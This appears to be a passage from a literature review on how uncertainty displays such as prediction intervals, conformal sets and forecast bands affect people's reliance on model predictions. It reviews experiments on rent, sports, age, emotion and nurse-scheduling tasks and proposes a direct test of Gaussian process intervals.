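
Final estimates were closest to the model's predictions in the group that saw the narrow bell curve, and farthest in the group that saw the prediction alone. People who saw the wide bell curve or the curve with two peaks ended up at least as close to the model as people who saw the prediction alone, although the curve with two peaks gives very little probability to the marked prediction. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty persuades people to agree with a model, whatever the size or shape of the uncertainty.

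This conclusion is stronger than the statistics support. With about 19 people per display, the effect of display type on the final distance from the model was marginal (p = 0.0715). The test also checked only for any difference among the five groups, and did not compare the four uncertainty displays together against showing no uncertainty. The distance people moved between their two estimates did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.17).

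The experiment could not measure over-reliance either. The apartments were hypothetical, and the scoring for the $30 bonus, which went to the three best participants, used the model's prediction as the true rent. Copying the model was therefore the best second answer, whichever display participants saw.

The main limitation for flagging hard inputs is that each participant saw the same spread for every apartment, so nobody had the chance to trust a narrow interval more than a wide one. In effect, the two bell-curve groups had constant-width 95% intervals of about ±$157 and ±$490. The widths also had no connection to the model's errors, because the model was a linear regression on 75 listings and McGrath and colleagues made the curves by hand.

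### Constant-width intervals make advice more persuasive

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found a similar effect on a much larger scale, with 17,615 participants in 12 studies. In most of the studies, participants predicted the outcome of a game, saw a forecast, and chose which of the two predictions to submit for a bonus. Some saw only the forecast, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also learned there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

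In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, although not every difference was significant. The effect did not depend on whether the interval was 75% or 95%, or on whether the advice was good or poor.

Within each sports study, every game's interval had the same width, such as ±15 points for football. These intervals gave no information about which games were hardest to predict, yet they still made people follow the forecasts more. A constant-width interval can therefore make people rely more on forecasts for easy and hard inputs alike.

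### When the width changes from case to case

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people respond to interval width. In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated US property prices before and after seeing an AI's interval. The first experiment used 12 houses per person, with intervals from ±3% to ±90% of the price. Holstein and colleagues measured reliance as how far a person moved from their first estimate toward the middle of the interval, as a share of the distance between the two.

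Reliance fell as the intervals widened (p < 0.001). If the study's uncertainty variable is the half-width as a share of the price, reliance in the fitted model falls from about 87% at ±3% to 57% at ±90%. These figures apply to people whose first estimate lay outside the interval and who had learned that the uncertainty came from noise. When the first estimate lay inside the interval, people moved only about 30% of the way, and the width made almost no difference. A wide interval is more likely to contain a person's first estimate, so it tends to confirm what they already believed.

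In the second experiment, each person judged 16 apartments. One group saw only the total interval, while the other also saw separate ratings for noise uncertainty and model uncertainty, each from very low to very high. Average reliance was similar, at 48% and 45% (p = 0.32). In the second group, reliance fell from 88% when both ratings were very low to 18% when both were very high. People reacted about equally to the two kinds of uncertainty, so a Gaussian process's ability to separate them may matter less to users than the total width.

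These are the clearest signs that people can use varying widths, but the conditions were favourable. Participants completed a tutorial, and those who failed the comprehension check twice could not take part. In the first experiment, Holstein and colleagues set each prediction's error at three quarters of the interval's half-width, so wider intervals always meant larger percentage errors. With real data, even correct widths rank errors far less reliably. Holstein and colleagues also analysed reliance rather than the accuracy of the final estimates, and no group saw constant-width intervals.

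In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs, with accuracy as the main outcome. One group saw the range covered by a neural network's three most likely ages, and learned that a wider range meant more uncertainty.

| What people saw | Mean absolute error in years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) |
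| The prediction | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) |
| The range | 8.0 (7.4 to 8.5) |
| The network on its own | 8.5 (8.3 to 8.7) |

Seeing the range reduced the error by 0.4 years compared with the prediction, but the confidence intervals overlap. A prediction presented as coming from a friendly AI called Pat also gave an error of 8.0 years. The range may still have helped people use the advice better. In cases where people usually guessed well and the network did badly, the range did not significantly increase their errors, whereas the other two most successful displays did.

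The strongest evidence for varying the amount of uncertainty shown comes from classification. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial with 450 people on three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in online comments and sorting names into types. One group worked alone, a second always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which contain more answers when the model is less certain. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, so comparing them is similar to comparing constant-width intervals with intervals that vary in width.

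People were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed sets on all three tasks, by between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations of individual accuracy. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed ones.

The conformal sets were also smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers instead of three, and people did best when the set contained a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the conformal sets on the emotion task from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%, although chance could explain the drop. Some of the benefit may therefore come from shorter lists rather than from the warning that a long list gives. In regression, varying the width of the intervals often hardly changes their average width, so varying-width intervals could lack this part of the benefit.

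### When the spread changes the best action

Uncertainty displays have a better record in tasks where people choose an action, several of which McGrath and colleagues review. In a game by Roulston and colleagues, players decided when to salt roads, and adding error bars to a snow forecast increased their profits. Adding explicit probabilities did not increase profits further. In a farming game by Greis and colleagues, players earned more when weather forecasts included uncertainty, and a simple display worked better than the full distribution.

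Fernandes and colleagues studied people deciding when to leave for a bus. Performance improved over time with every display tested. Quantile dotplots, which show a distribution as a small number of equally likely dots, produced the most consistent performance. A person can judge the risk of missing the bus by counting the dots before a given time.

The spread has a clear use in these tasks. Suppose a council expects a temperature of 2°C, and salting costs a tenth as much as leaving an icy road untreated. It should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. If the forecast's standard deviation is 1°C, that chance is about 2% and the council should not salt. If it is 3°C, the chance is about 25% and the council should. In the rent experiment, by contrast, people had to name a single number. A wide interval was only a reason to give their own guess more weight, and it didn't show whether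 the model's estimate was too high or too low.

An interval alone may not be enough to choose an action. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a conformal set is not well defined. For example, a 90% interval from €800 to €1,200 for a rent does not give the chance that the rent exceeds €1,000. Software can calculate that chance from the full distribution a Gaussian process provides, but its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

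### People misread the width

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) note that decision makers often have difficulty using an AI's confidence values to learn when to trust a prediction. With intervals, this difficulty arises partly because people misread them.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave 16 hospital nurses and shift planners forecasts of care demand and staff absences. A shaded band showed a 95% prediction interval that was wider on some days than on others. Participants named the days that fitted various descriptions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are lower when participants named wrong days or missed right ones.

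| Question | No band | Band | Band and last month's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When is the care forecast least uncertain? | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants could read the forecasts but not their uncertainty. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest, so they mistook days with many expected absences for days when absences were hard to predict. If users make the same mistake with rents, they will treat the most expensive flats as the least certain, even if the interval widths match the errors well.

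Rollwagen and colleagues tried two remedies. A note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast did not stop the errors. When they added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what happened, people found more of the most uncertain absence days. Their score for the care forecast fell, but not significantly. Because this version always came last, practice may also explain the improvement.

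The band also reduced people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly change how well they answered the questions about the forecasts. Even some people who broadly understood the band did not know how to act on it. One planner suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

Simpler formats and training look more promising. Holstein and colleagues wrote their intervals as text, which has no peak to misread, and trained participants before the task. Participants responded to interval width, but the study had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much the training helped. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which expressing uncertainty as frequencies, such as 7 cases in 10, helped people adjust their reliance. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend colour-coded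 risk levels and written warnings instead of bands, but have not yet tested these.

Even a user who understands that a wide interval means an uncertain prediction may blame the model rather than the difficulty of the case. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, some people liked a house price range because it acknowledged other possibilities. Another thought a range showed "too much fluctuation". Such a user might lose trust in all the predictions, including those with narrow intervals.

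### The marked prediction acts as an anchor

Anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen, may explain why the curve with two peaks in the rent experiment did not move people away from the marked prediction.

One possible remedy is to record people's own estimates before they see the prediction. Chu and colleagues tested this with age estimates, and the average error was 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 when people saw the prediction from the start. Participants in the rent experiment also committed to a first estimate, but still moved towards the marked prediction.

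Another option is to leave out the central value. The age range had no marked centre, and its error was slightly lower than the single prediction's. But the range also shows uncertainty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the central value. A cleaner test would show two groups the same intervals and mark the central value for only one group.

### An interval can make a model look more reliable

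An interval may raise trust because it looks rigorous or honest. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an advisor who claims to know exactly what will happen is less credible. They also suggest that people use the interval to check their own guess, and may feel compelled to switch to the advisor's forecast if their guess falls outside it. McGrath and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which intervals increased trust only when people had little else to think about.

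Gaertig and Simmons found that intervals raised reliance whether or not they gave participants information about the advisor's past performance. Showing nurses last month's forecasts as a record of past performance did not significantly change their trust.

More cautious wording can make people rely on an AI too little. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's advice, without making them more accurate or helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

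### The person may have no better answer

A person can read the width correctly, rely less on the model when the interval is wide, and still make a worse decision. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. This reliance was appropriate, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

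The conformal set trial shows the same overlap. People working alone were less accurate on examples where the model gave larger sets. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On the emotion task it was right 67% of the time, while people using the conformal sets were right 59% of the time. In a house price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people also tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

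One tested remedy is to teach people where the AI tends to fail. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with an AI that answers questions about short texts. Crowd workers answered selected examples, saw how they and the AI had done, and wrote down when to trust the AI on similar questions. About half correctly identified the kind of question the AI got wrong, and those workers' performance improved. They may have been more capable to begin with, so their results could overstate the benefit of teaching.

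Teaching cannot help if the person is no better than the model on the hard inputs. The person then needs new information, such as from a visit to the flat, or has to pass the case to a more accurate expert. None of these experiments offered either option, although in practice a wide interval is often meant to prompt one of them.

### No direct test of Gaussian process intervals

None of these experiments compared how people use a Gaussian process's intervals with how they use constant-width neural network intervals, and none is known to have used a Gaussian process.

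| Experiment | Source of the uncertainty shown | Did it vary between cases? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Made by hand | No | Prediction alone |
| Gaertig and Simmons, sports studies | Past data or betting odds | No | Forecast alone |
| Holstein and colleagues, first experiment | Simulated | Yes | Similar intervals with a different explanation |
| Chu and colleagues | A neural network's three likeliest ages | Yes | Prediction alone |
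| Cresswell and colleagues | Neural networks, with conformal calibration | Yes | Fixed-size sets |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Made by hand | Yes | Forecast alone |

A direct test could use the four sets of intervals described earlier, with constant and varying widths around each model's predictions, all calibrated to the same coverage. Participants would give an estimate before and after seeing the interval. The analysis would measure whether they shifted their estimates further towards the model's prediction when its error was small, and whether their final estimates improved.

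Such a trial would have to be large. Chu and colleagues had about 83 people per group, enough to detect a one-year difference in average error with 93% probability. They would have needed about 340 people per group to have an 80% probability of detecting the 0.4-year advantage of the range over the single prediction.
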